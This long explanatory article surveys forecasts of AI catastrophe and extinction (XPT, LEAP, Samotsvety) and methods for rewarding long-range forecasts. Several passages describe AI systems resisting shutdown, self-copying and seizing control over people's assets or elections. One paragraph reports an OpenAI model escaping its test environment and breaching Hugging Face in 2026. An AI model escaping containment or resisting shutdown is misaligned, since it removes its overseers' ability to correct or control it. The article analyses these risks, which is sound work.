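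LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, used nearly the same definition of catastrophe but asked about two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the median expert's answers for each.

| Forecasters | Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
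|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT domain experts | AI catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| XPT superforecasters | Extinction from AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| XPT domain experts | Extinction from AI | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | AI catastrophe | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | AI catastrophe | 1% | 5% | 10% |

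The XPT experts' figures for 2050 and 2100 are close to LEAP's figures for a rapid-progress scenario. This doesn't show that expert opinion has stayed the same, because LEAP's figures assume that scenario and the two groups were drawn from different populations. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of its superforecasters.

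LEAP also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Assuming it happens, both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. For the median expert, this implies an overall chance of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

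The forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) gave a 25% chance of "misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe". APS stands for advanced, planning and strategically aware, so the estimate assumes that no other catastrophe happens before anyone builds such systems. A takeover could leave most people alive, in which case it would count as neither a catastrophe nor an extinction in the XPT. Eleven people gave forecasts, ranging from 3% to 91.5%, and the 25% figure comes from the geometric mean of their odds, excluding the highest and lowest. The five members who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before joining gave a combined 14%.

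Metaculus forecasts were lower soon after the XPT results came out in July 2023. Hadshar lists 3.99% for an AI failure that reduces the human population by more than 10% by 2100, and 1.9% for extinction. Members can change their forecasts at any time, so the site's figures in late 2026 may differ a good deal from these.

A much looser definition can make a disaster look both likely and near. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) describes a late 2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. According to the research team's summary, *Prioritizing risks from AI*, the experts gave each of 18 risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years. "Catastrophic" meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential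 for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the experts saw a one-in-five chance of AI either acquiring dangerous weapons abilities or doing damage that might kill millions. That sentence omits that a financial loss with no deaths could also count.

Definitions explain only part of the gap between Samotsvety and the XPT. Both groups' forecasts assumed AGI by 2070 and defined AGI similarly. Samotsvety gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe, a term that usually covers permanent loss of control as well as extinction. The XPT superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200. A comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* says the two sets of forecasts are hard to compare, but that such a large difference probably reflects a large disagreement.

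Answers to the same question show that little of the disagreement in the XPT was about when AGI would arrive. Among participants who answered it, the experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 2%, about nine times the superforecasters' 0.225%. When both groups assumed AGI by 2070, the figures rose to 6% and 1%, so the experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters'.

### Why months of debate changed few minds

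*The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that the XPT's organisers hoped to produce good predictions by combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, and even though there was money on offer for persuading others.

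Their arguments covered most of the public debate, and no experiment available in 2022 could have settled their disagreements. Participants who expected little risk argued that millions of people live in remote places, that an AI would gain little from the effort of killing them, and that humans would defend themselves. Others replied that an AI could use engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, might act first to prevent people from shutting it down, and would need to succeed only once. They also disagreed about whether people would hand control of critical systems to AI because it was efficient or refuse because it was risky.

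*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views. People risk little by doing this when the outcome is decades away and nobody will score their forecasts. As evidence, the paper reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

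The difference between short-run and long-run forecasts is weak evidence of bias. Someone who believes that AI becomes dangerous only once it greatly surpasses humans should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The mistaken guesses about other people's views are stronger evidence, because participants could have learned those views from the discussion.

In comments on the institute's announcement, several participants blamed the format. They described written threads in which a reply could take more than a week, and teams of about a dozen people, mostly anonymous. One wished for calls in which people could examine each other's assumptions. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. As a result, many teams lost the people whose knowledge was supposed to inform the debate.

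### What the disagreement rested on

The institute's next study had far fewer participants, and they could talk by video call as well as online. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The institute recruited the concerned participants, all domain experts, through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on reading and discussion, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

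The sceptics and the concerned group forecast the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said they changed their forecasts for reasons other than the opposing side's arguments. Both groups could summarise the opposing case well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement.

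The study then looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who trusted demonstrations more than theory, while its absence would reassure the concerned group, since years of progress would have passed without the capabilities they feared. But participants' own numbers implied that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap for the median pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

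The sceptics could not have expected the answer to any near-term question to bring them up to the concerned group's view. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.12% and says that a certain discovery would raise her estimate to 20%. She can give that discovery at most a 0.6% chance, because a 0.6% chance of a 20% risk already makes up her whole 0.12% estimate.

In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face, as Axios mentions in its report on the expert survey. The sceptics said this sort of real-world demonstration would influence them, although breaking into another company's systems is different from a model copying itself or resisting shutdown. LEAP's ninth wave closed before the incident, so that panel's estimates do not take it into account.

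The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping events by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450.

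Much of the dispute about this century therefore concerns what happens after AI becomes very capable. The sceptics expected the world to keep changing slowly and thought that killing everyone would remain difficult. The concerned group started from the fate of other species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. They also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

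One reader of the study suggested that this last difference arises because anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. He thought this one's failure to persuade people with excellent forecasting records was strong evidence against it. His argument depends on a good record on short-term questions carrying over to judgements about AI and extinction.

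### What a forecasting record can settle

Accuracy on the XPT's 38 resolved questions was almost unrelated to views on long-term risks, and the Forecasting Research Institute found none of the correlations statistically significant. The results therefore give no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction risk on the grounds that they are better forecasters, or the experts' 3% on the grounds that they were less wrong about AI benchmarks.

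With only 38 questions, on subjects from hydrogen to mathematics, a modest relationship could easily go unnoticed, so these results do not show that skill is irrelevant. A track record can still help identify careless forecasters. But forecasters with good records also disagree. Samotsvety chose most of its members for their accuracy, and its estimates were much higher than those of the XPT superforecasters.

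More results will arrive in 2030, but many of them will be weak evidence about which group to trust. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 (99% divided by 91%). The catastrophe forecasts are even harder to test. If there were no AI catastrophe by the end of the century, the result would favour the superforecasters' 2.13% over the experts' 12% by only 1.11 to 1.

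### Asking people for very small probabilities

Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million. Few people have experience that would help them distinguish this from one in 100,000, and ordinary scoring gives forecasters almost no feedback on the difference.

The answer format can then affect an estimate more than the person's beliefs do. The institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. In a follow-up survey, it showed people examples of unlikely events and asked for odds in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower.

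People asked for a percentage probably tend to choose numbers between 1 and 99, while "1 in X" makes them think of rare events such as lottery wins and lightning strikes. The follow-up also added examples, so the comparison doesn't show whether the examples or the odds format had the greater effect. Commenters on the institute's announcement proposed separating the two by giving one group examples of common events and another group examples of rare ones.

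An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought that the format had affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would matter. The two groups' median estimates for extinction differ by a factor of eight, and a format effect a thousand times weaker than the public's would still change estimates by a factor of 1,000.

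Breaking a question into parts can change the answer. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from a community forecast of a 33% chance that a disaster will kill at least a tenth of humanity this century. It multiplies this by a 40% chance that AI would be the cause to get 13.2%. That is more than three times the 3.99% that Metaculus members gave when asked directly about an AI disaster, though the two figures may come from different dates and different people.

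When estimates differ by several orders of magnitude, the choice of average also matters a lot. Suppose five forecasters say 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The median is 1% and the mean is 12%. An official who thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right should use the mean to calculate expected losses, but one forecaster's estimate accounts for four-fifths of it. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that means are misleading for this kind of problem. His model gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, but he prefers to say that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. That could be true even if there were a substantial chance that the risk is far higher, and an official deciding on a precaution would most need to know about that chance.

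### The case against using these numbers

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base decisions on any estimate of existential risk from AI. They reissued the essay in October 2026 because these estimates had become more prominent in public debate. In a new preface, they write that the latest estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024.

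They object to governments using estimates of existential risk to justify policy, because a government has to explain its reasons to the people it restricts. They accept that companies and researchers may find such estimates useful. The essay also supports forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, and Narayanan advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable.

According to the essay, a forecaster can defend a probability only with the frequency of similar past events, a reliable model, or personal judgement. An insurer uses the first when it estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. The set of similar cases is called a reference class, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI does not have one. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent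 AI or lose control of it.

They concede that uniqueness is a matter of degree and that every forecast relies on imperfect comparisons. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects reference classes for this risk while accepting that superhuman AGI is in a real sense unprecedented. Such comparisons can show that a forecaster has overlooked something, but they cannot decide between estimates of 0.4% and 3%, because the result depends on which comparison one chooses. The sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 study chose different comparisons, and after eight weeks of discussion they had not agreed on a better one.

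Forecasters can estimate a risk without past cases if they have a model whose assumptions are sound. For example, scientists can estimate the risk of human extinction from an asteroid because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and end most farming. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI risk depends on technology and government, for which no comparable theory exists.

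The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the problem into steps and estimated the probability of each. According to Hadshar's summary, he gave a 65% chance that by 2070 it becomes feasible to build advanced systems that can plan and are strategically aware, and 80% that there will be strong incentives to deploy them. He gave 40% that safe versions will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive, and 65% that some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause great damage, such as more than $1 trillion. Multiplying these probabilities gives about 14%.

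Carlsmith's steps let a critic say exactly where the estimate goes wrong. Someone who accepts the first two figures but replaces the last two with 10% and 20% gets 1%. This makes the disagreement easier to investigate, but Narayanan and Kapoor are right that multiplying four judgements doesn't produce a validated model.

### Personal judgement and rare events

The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement, and the essay's main evidence about it is how widely the XPT's answers varied. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures near zero. In their written reasons, participants speculated, without a quantitative model, about superhuman persuasion and AI systems that cool the planet to run faster.

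*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable and complement scenarios and qualitative predictions. Accountability is clearly useful for forecasts of AI progress, which can be checked against outcomes every few months. Probabilities of extinction have a more limited use. They cannot establish the size of the risk, but they show how much experts disagree. Two people who both call the risk "serious" may differ by a factor of 100, and the disagreement persists after long discussion. An official who sees only the median of 3% would miss this.

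Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that a forecaster could exaggerate rare risks without anyone being able to detect it. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who knows it too but never forecasts less than 1%. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it takes about 100 million questions to be 95% sure that the first will have the better log score. With the Brier score, it takes about a trillion.

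These figures depend heavily on that set-up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, about 100,000 questions would be enough under the log score, and roughly 1,000 if every event had a true chance below 1%. Exaggeration on the scale that worries Narayanan and Kapoor would be even easier to detect. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events expects three to happen. If the true chance of each is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen, an outcome that would have only a 5% chance if the forecaster were right.

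An institution could therefore test forecasters on hundreds of rare events, such as bank failures, dam collapses and sudden resignations. It would learn whether they tend to exaggerate small risks, but not whether they exaggerate the risk of human extinction from AI. Their argument is correct about ordinary track records, which contain few rare events, and about extinction, which no one can test repeatedly.

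They suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because a high estimate can signal commitment within the AI safety community. They add that the log score penalizes a forecast that is too low far more than one that is too high, so an uncertain forecaster should choose the upper end of her range. More precisely, under a proper scoring rule such as the log score, her expected score is best when she reports the mean. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2%, she should report about 1%, which is also the correct figure for calculating expected losses.

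The estimates could also be too low. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and LEAP's experts expect faster progress to bring more danger. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave underestimation aside because, they argue, people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof. That argument concerns political fairness and doesn't make a low estimate more likely to be true.

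### Justifying a policy to the public

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify. The ban would certainly burden companies and users, and the government would have to defend it with a risk estimate that its own experts cannot explain.

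Declining to act also depends on a judgement about the risk. A government that rejects a precaution as too expensive is assuming that the precaution would reduce the risk too little to justify the cost. In 2011 President Obama's advisers reportedly put the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a particular town in Pakistan at anywhere from 35% to 95%. Obama questioned whether the figures disguised uncertainty, but he still had to decide whether to order a raid.

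Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in their essay that restricting AI development would be unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A reader objected on similar grounds that if nobody can estimate the risk well enough to justify restrictions, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would raise it. Unregulated development may also expose people to a danger they never accepted, so governments that allow it have a duty to justify their policy too.

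These replies show that governments cannot avoid judgements about probability, but not that a survey median is a sufficient public reason for a policy. A legislator can defend an inspection rule by describing what a model did in a test, how an attacker could use that ability and which safeguard failed. Voters and companies can dispute each part of that argument. If the legislator cites only a median expert estimate of 5%, they can do little except ask for the reasons behind it.

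People also interpret the same number very differently. When Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, she called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for an estimate about a thousand times lower. They describe experts turning vague fears into precise-looking figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

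Another of the essay's readers argued that AI risk has no clear baseline, a problem that more accurate forecasts would not solve. To know how much a policy would change the risk, a policymaker needs an estimate of the risk without it. One can calculate the danger from an asteroid if nobody tries to deflect it. But AI companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development, so it is unclear what doing nothing about the risk would mean. An estimate of 5% may already assume years of safety work and new laws.

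### Learning from smaller harms

Forecasts of smaller disasters avoid part of the problem because they can be checked. In the Financial Times in September 2026, the economist Tim Harford describes a project in which AI systems forecast losses from £1 billion or 1,000 lives to a tenth of the world's population. He notes that people can observe the smaller losses and might learn something from them about the larger ones. LEAP's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion serves the same purpose. If no such event has occurred by the late 2030s, forecasters who considered it likely should lower their estimates, and their other forecasts of AI harm will deserve less trust.

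Extrapolating from small disasters to catastrophe is much less reliable. Suppose AI accidents that kill at least 1,000 people happen once a decade, and accidents ten times as deadly are ten times as rare. An accident that killed 800 million people would then happen about once in eight million years, which is a chance of around 0.001% over the rest of this century. If accidents had to be 100 times as deadly to be ten times as rare, it would happen about once in 9,000 years, and the chance would be around 0.8%. A few decades of small accidents might not show which assumption is closer to the truth.

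Large and small AI disasters may also have different causes. LEAP's forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. A record of such accidents would help a government regulate power grids and hospitals. It would be less useful for predicting whether an AI system would try to take control, and a government that waited for a small takeover attempt might not get a second chance to respond. Some participants in the LEAP survey, however, expected warning events to lead to protective laws before any catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

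### Policies that do not depend on the exact figure

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. One reader agreed but added that the policies should also be adequate if the risk is high. Together these conditions favour measures such as better security at AI companies and prompt reporting of accidents, which would be worth having even if they only helped with ordinary crime and equipment failures.

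The XPT offers some evidence that people can agree on priorities without agreeing on the risk. Participants said how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different threats to humanity. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share, even though the experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. But when asked how to spend $50 billion in a world that had spent nothing on these threats, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first in their final answers. They apparently thought that AI risk received too little money at the time, not that it was the greatest danger.

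Agreement is harder when a precaution has serious downsides. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of today's population would mean about 800 million deaths. Multiplying that by the XPT superforecasters' 2.13% gives 17 million expected deaths by 2100, and the experts' 12% gives 96 million. Either figure would justify almost any measure that lowered the risk noticeably and had only minor downsides. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the same multiplication could justify nearly anything, including a halt to AI development, on the basis of guesses. A halt could delay medicines and other benefits that would save lives, so whether it was worthwhile could depend on which group's estimate was right and how much a halt would reduce the risk. No existing forecast is reliable enough to settle either question.

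## How to reward forecasts that cannot be checked in time

Most estimates of AI catastrophe refer to 2050 or 2100. Markets and forecasting platforms reward people only after a question resolves, so they give forecasters little reason to think carefully about such distant dates, and none to warn of human extinction. Researchers have looked for other ways to reward careful answers, or to judge whose answers deserve trust.

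### Long waits and bets that nobody can collect

A contract with a 50% chance of paying $1 in ten years has an expected payment of 50 cents. A buyer who could earn 5% a year elsewhere should pay at most 0.50/1.05¹⁰ for it, or about 31 cents. Someone buying "no" has to wait just as long, so she should also pay at most 31 cents. The exchange needs $1 from the two of them together, so they cannot trade. People who believe the chance is 50% therefore have no reason to correct any price between 31 and 69 cents.

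Prices of unlikely events can be even further from what people believe. Someone who gives an AI disaster a 5% chance over the same ten years would pay up to 3 cents for "yes" and up to 58 cents for "no". If "yes" cost 40 cents, eight times her estimate, "no" would cost 60 cents, which is still more than she would pay. She might profit sooner by selling when other traders changed their minds, but she would then be betting on their opinions as much as on the disaster.

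An exchange can reduce this problem by paying interest on the value of open positions. If it paid the full 5%, waiting would cost traders nothing and the contract would again be worth 50 cents. At 3% it would be worth about 40 cents. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in 2024, and Polymarket introduced a similar reward for some long-dated markets in 2025. Both companies can change their rates, so traders cannot count on today's rates lasting ten years.

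Paying interest on traders' stakes doesn't fix markets on human extinction. The price of a contract that pays if humanity dies out should be close to zero whatever traders believe, because no one could spend the winnings. Scoring forecasts doesn't work either, because scores can only be calculated if humanity survives, so a forecaster who honestly said 10% will always score worse than one who said 0.1%. The problem is less severe for questions about AI catastrophe, because up to 90% of people might survive to collect, but traders would have to trust that the exchange and the currency would survive too.

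Two people can try to avoid the problem by having the sceptic pay first. The sceptic gives the pessimist $100 now, and she repays $200 in ten years if humanity still exists. But if she can borrow $100 from a bank at 5%, she would owe only $163 after ten years, and extinction would cancel that debt too. Her refusal to bet would therefore be weak evidence about her beliefs.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

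Reciprocal scoring replaces the unknown outcome with other people's forecasts. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two groups that cannot communicate, and pays each person by how close her forecast is to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to work hard and answer honestly, her best guess of its median is her own best estimate of the truth. *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it too.

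Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, model a forecaster who cares about being right, with weight α, and about the prize, with weight π. If T is her estimate of the truth and M is her guess of what the others will say, her best answer is

f = (αT + πM)/(α + π)

In the model, everyone receives independent and unbiased evidence, so a forecaster expects the other group's answer to match her own estimate, and she reports what she believes. A larger prize then makes her work harder without making her less honest. But if she believes the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%, expects the others to say 3%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, she should answer 4.75%. Honest reporting therefore depends on her trusting the other group's judgement, and many forecasters would not trust it on AI risk.

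Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions that resolved within a month, such as the price of oil and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly divided 1,284 online participants into three groups. One competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes. Another competed to match the forecasts of 17 superforecasters. The third, a control group, received prizes by lottery, regardless of accuracy.

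| Group | Median error relative to the control group's mean |
|---|---|
| Rewarded for matching outcomes | −0.53 |
| Rewarded for matching superforecasters | −0.52 |
| No reward for accuracy | −0.34 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 |

The errors are in standard deviations, and lower numbers are better. Participants who tried to match the superforecasters were as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the outcome itself, and both groups were more accurate than the control group. On a broader measure that also scored the ranges people gave, those rewarded for predicting the outcome did slightly better (−0.61 against −0.51).

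The experiment shows that people will work for this kind of reward, but the test was easy in one respect, because the superforecasters whose answers served as the target were competing for prizes based on the actual outcomes. A panel that forecasts extinction by 2100 can't be scored against the outcome in time, so the panel and the people trying to match its answers could all be wrong and still earn their prizes.

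A second study in the same paper, from the summer of 2020, shows how this can happen. Two teams of about a dozen top forecasters predicted American COVID-19 deaths, both overall and under various government policies, and were paid for matching the other team's median. The teams had no contact but ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Their forecasts of total deaths, however, were much too low. The combined median for 2021 was about 110,000 deaths, with only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but about 317,000 people died in the first nine months of that year. The teams' agreement therefore did not guarantee that either was right about the pandemic's size.

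In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, though their answers differed from their beliefs by only about 15% on average. Their most common reason was that their own team's median seemed a good predictor of the other team's, even if it was inaccurate.

The greatest danger is that everyone settles on an obvious answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They could all say zero without any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Once the others have settled on one of these answers, nobody gains by giving a different one. Karger and colleagues show that careful work becomes the only stable choice if everyone knows that at least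 one participant will do it, and if everyone who does it will reach the same answer.

Forecasters of AI risk do not meet the last condition, as the XPT showed. Its published medians would now be an obvious answer to copy, and a forecaster's best answer would depend on which group she had to match. For extinction from AI by 2100, her best answer would be about 0.38% if that group were superforecasters and about 3% if it were AI experts.

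The method also gives people a reason to ignore evidence that others may not have. Its proponents reply that large teams share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). But the median moves very little unless many team members also find the evidence convincing. An engineer with an unusual but correct argument about AI could lose money by relying on it.

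These weaknesses matter less if an organisation already trusts its forecasters' judgement and mainly needs to motivate them to put in effort. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend using reciprocal scoring alongside ordinary accuracy scores. They argue that better forecasts would be worth having even if accuracy improved only modestly, and only for forecasts one to five years ahead.

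### Letting a later panel decide

Some questions about AI have no agreed way to measure the answer, even after the deadline. Intersubjective resolution settles them by asking a panel what happened. LEAP plans to use this method to decide whether AGI exists. It avoids the odd combinations of exams and Atari games that fixed criteria can require, but readers can easily mistake a forecast of the panel's opinion for the probability of the event.

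LEAP's first report, published in November 2025, contained this mistake. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, completes years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the closest match to reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, and FRI reported this as a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would happen.

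A reader pointed out that the scenario closest to reality might still describe it poorly. A more serious problem was that the answer was an expected share of votes, like the price of Iowa's first election contracts, rather than a probability. FRI accepted the criticism and now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario.

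The correction matters because very different beliefs can produce the same answer. One expert might think there is a 23% chance that AI will advance so fast that the whole panel chooses "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will choose it. Another might be sure that progress will be moderate but that 23% of the panel will exaggerate it by choosing "rapid". Both expect "rapid" to get 23% of the votes. A government should prepare for rapid progress if it shares the first expert's view, but could mostly plan for moderate progress if it shares the second's. If the first expert gave the most likely share instead of the average, she would answer 0% without having changed her view of AI.

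FRI could avoid the ambiguity by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will choose "rapid", or by publishing each expert's range of possible vote shares. Forecasters would still have to predict how their colleagues will interpret phrases such as "worthy of a Pulitzer Prize". Panellists who are also forecasters might be tempted to vote for the result they predicted, though one vote among more than 300 would rarely change the outcome.

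Intersubjective resolution can also reward forecasts about distant events sooner. FRI could ask forecasters today what probability the median expert will give in 2030 to an AI catastrophe by 2100, and pay them in 2030. A forecaster who expects the future panel to be better informed and unbiased should give her own current estimate, which should already reflect any change she can foresee. But a forecaster who believes the risk is 10% and expects the panel to keep underestimating it at 3% would earn more by saying 3%. This rewards predicting expert opinion, which could change because of new evidence or because a view became fashionable.

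### Finding questions that resolve sooner

Another approach is to score people on near-term cruxes, like those in the 2023 study of AI sceptics and concerned experts. The difficulty is finding events that are both informative and reasonably likely to occur.

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each person first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would greatly change this estimate. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases assuming that an earlier event in the chain had already happened. The result was a tree in which each branch led to a different estimate of the extinction risk. The researchers turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions.

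One question is whether AI systems will take certain kinds of control over people's lives by 2030. It resolves yes if, for example, AI systems in some country freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year, or stop at least 5% of voting-age adults from taking part in a national election.

To see how the answer would change an estimate, take an invented forecaster who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and the chance of this event at 10%. She says that the event would raise her estimate to 23%. Her estimate if it doesn't happen, x, must then satisfy

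0.05 = (0.10 × 0.23) + (0.90 × x)

which makes x equal to 3%. In 2030 her estimate should therefore either rise by 18 percentage points or fall by two. The average change is (0.10 × 18) + (0.90 × 2), or 3.6 points. If she gave the event only a 1% chance and would react just as strongly to it, the average change would be about 0.36 points. A shocking but very unlikely event is therefore a poor choice of question.

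McCaslin and colleagues used a similar principle to compare questions from their interviews with popular questions about AI on two forecasting platforms. Eight superforecasters gave the probabilities needed to calculate how informative each question was. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison were more informative than all ten platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. For questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was 11, but with so few questions and forecasters this difference was not statistically significant.

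Some of this advantage was to be expected, because the researchers asked for events that would change people's views on extinction, while platform users choose questions for many reasons. Even the best question scored only 6.3% of the maximum for informativeness, and the best platform question scored 0.28%. The top question is whether AI will have caused deaths on a large scale by 2050 without an effective response. A warning from it would come only after many people had died, and possibly long after a government needed to act.

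The interviews also produced questions on subjects that were less common on the platforms. Questions about concrete harms from AI made up 20% of the interview set but 7% of the platform set, and questions about whether developers can align AI with human intentions made up 20% of the interview set but 12% of the platform set. The experts found questions about alignment and advanced abilities more informative than the superforecasters did, while the superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harms. All the experts were very worried about AI and all the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so it is unclear from the study whether these preferences came from their expertise or from their views on the risk.

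An institution that uses conditional trees can score only part of each forecast. In 2030 it can score the invented forecaster's 10% estimate for the event, but not her judgement that the event would justify a 23% risk of extinction. She could have excellent scores on every near-term question and still draw the wrong conclusions from the answers. The institution can, however, check whether she changes her estimate as she said she would. A government could also agree in advance to review its policy if the event happens, which would prevent officials from deciding afterwards that the event had never mattered.

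The method takes a lot of work. It took more than 20 interviews and 75 carefully written questions to produce a handful of questions that clearly stood out. The researchers suggest shorter interviews, fewer questions and using language models to help.

### Does short-term skill last?

The remaining option is to trust people who have forecast well over shorter periods. This needs no new payment system, but it depends on skill carrying over from events a year away to events decades away. Evidence on this is rare. Open Philanthropy's review, *How feasible is long range forecasting*, found that past forecasts were often too vague to judge or impossible to check, and that forecasters seldom said how confident they were.

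*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) provides the best direct test. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked experts and educated generalists which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which countries' borders would change. By 2022 all these questions had answers. The table compares the forecasters' Brier scores (lower is better) with those of a simple rule that gives every country the average rate of change over the period. The rule has an unfair advantage because nobody could have known that rate in advance.

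| Subject | Years ahead | Experts | Generalists | Average-rate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
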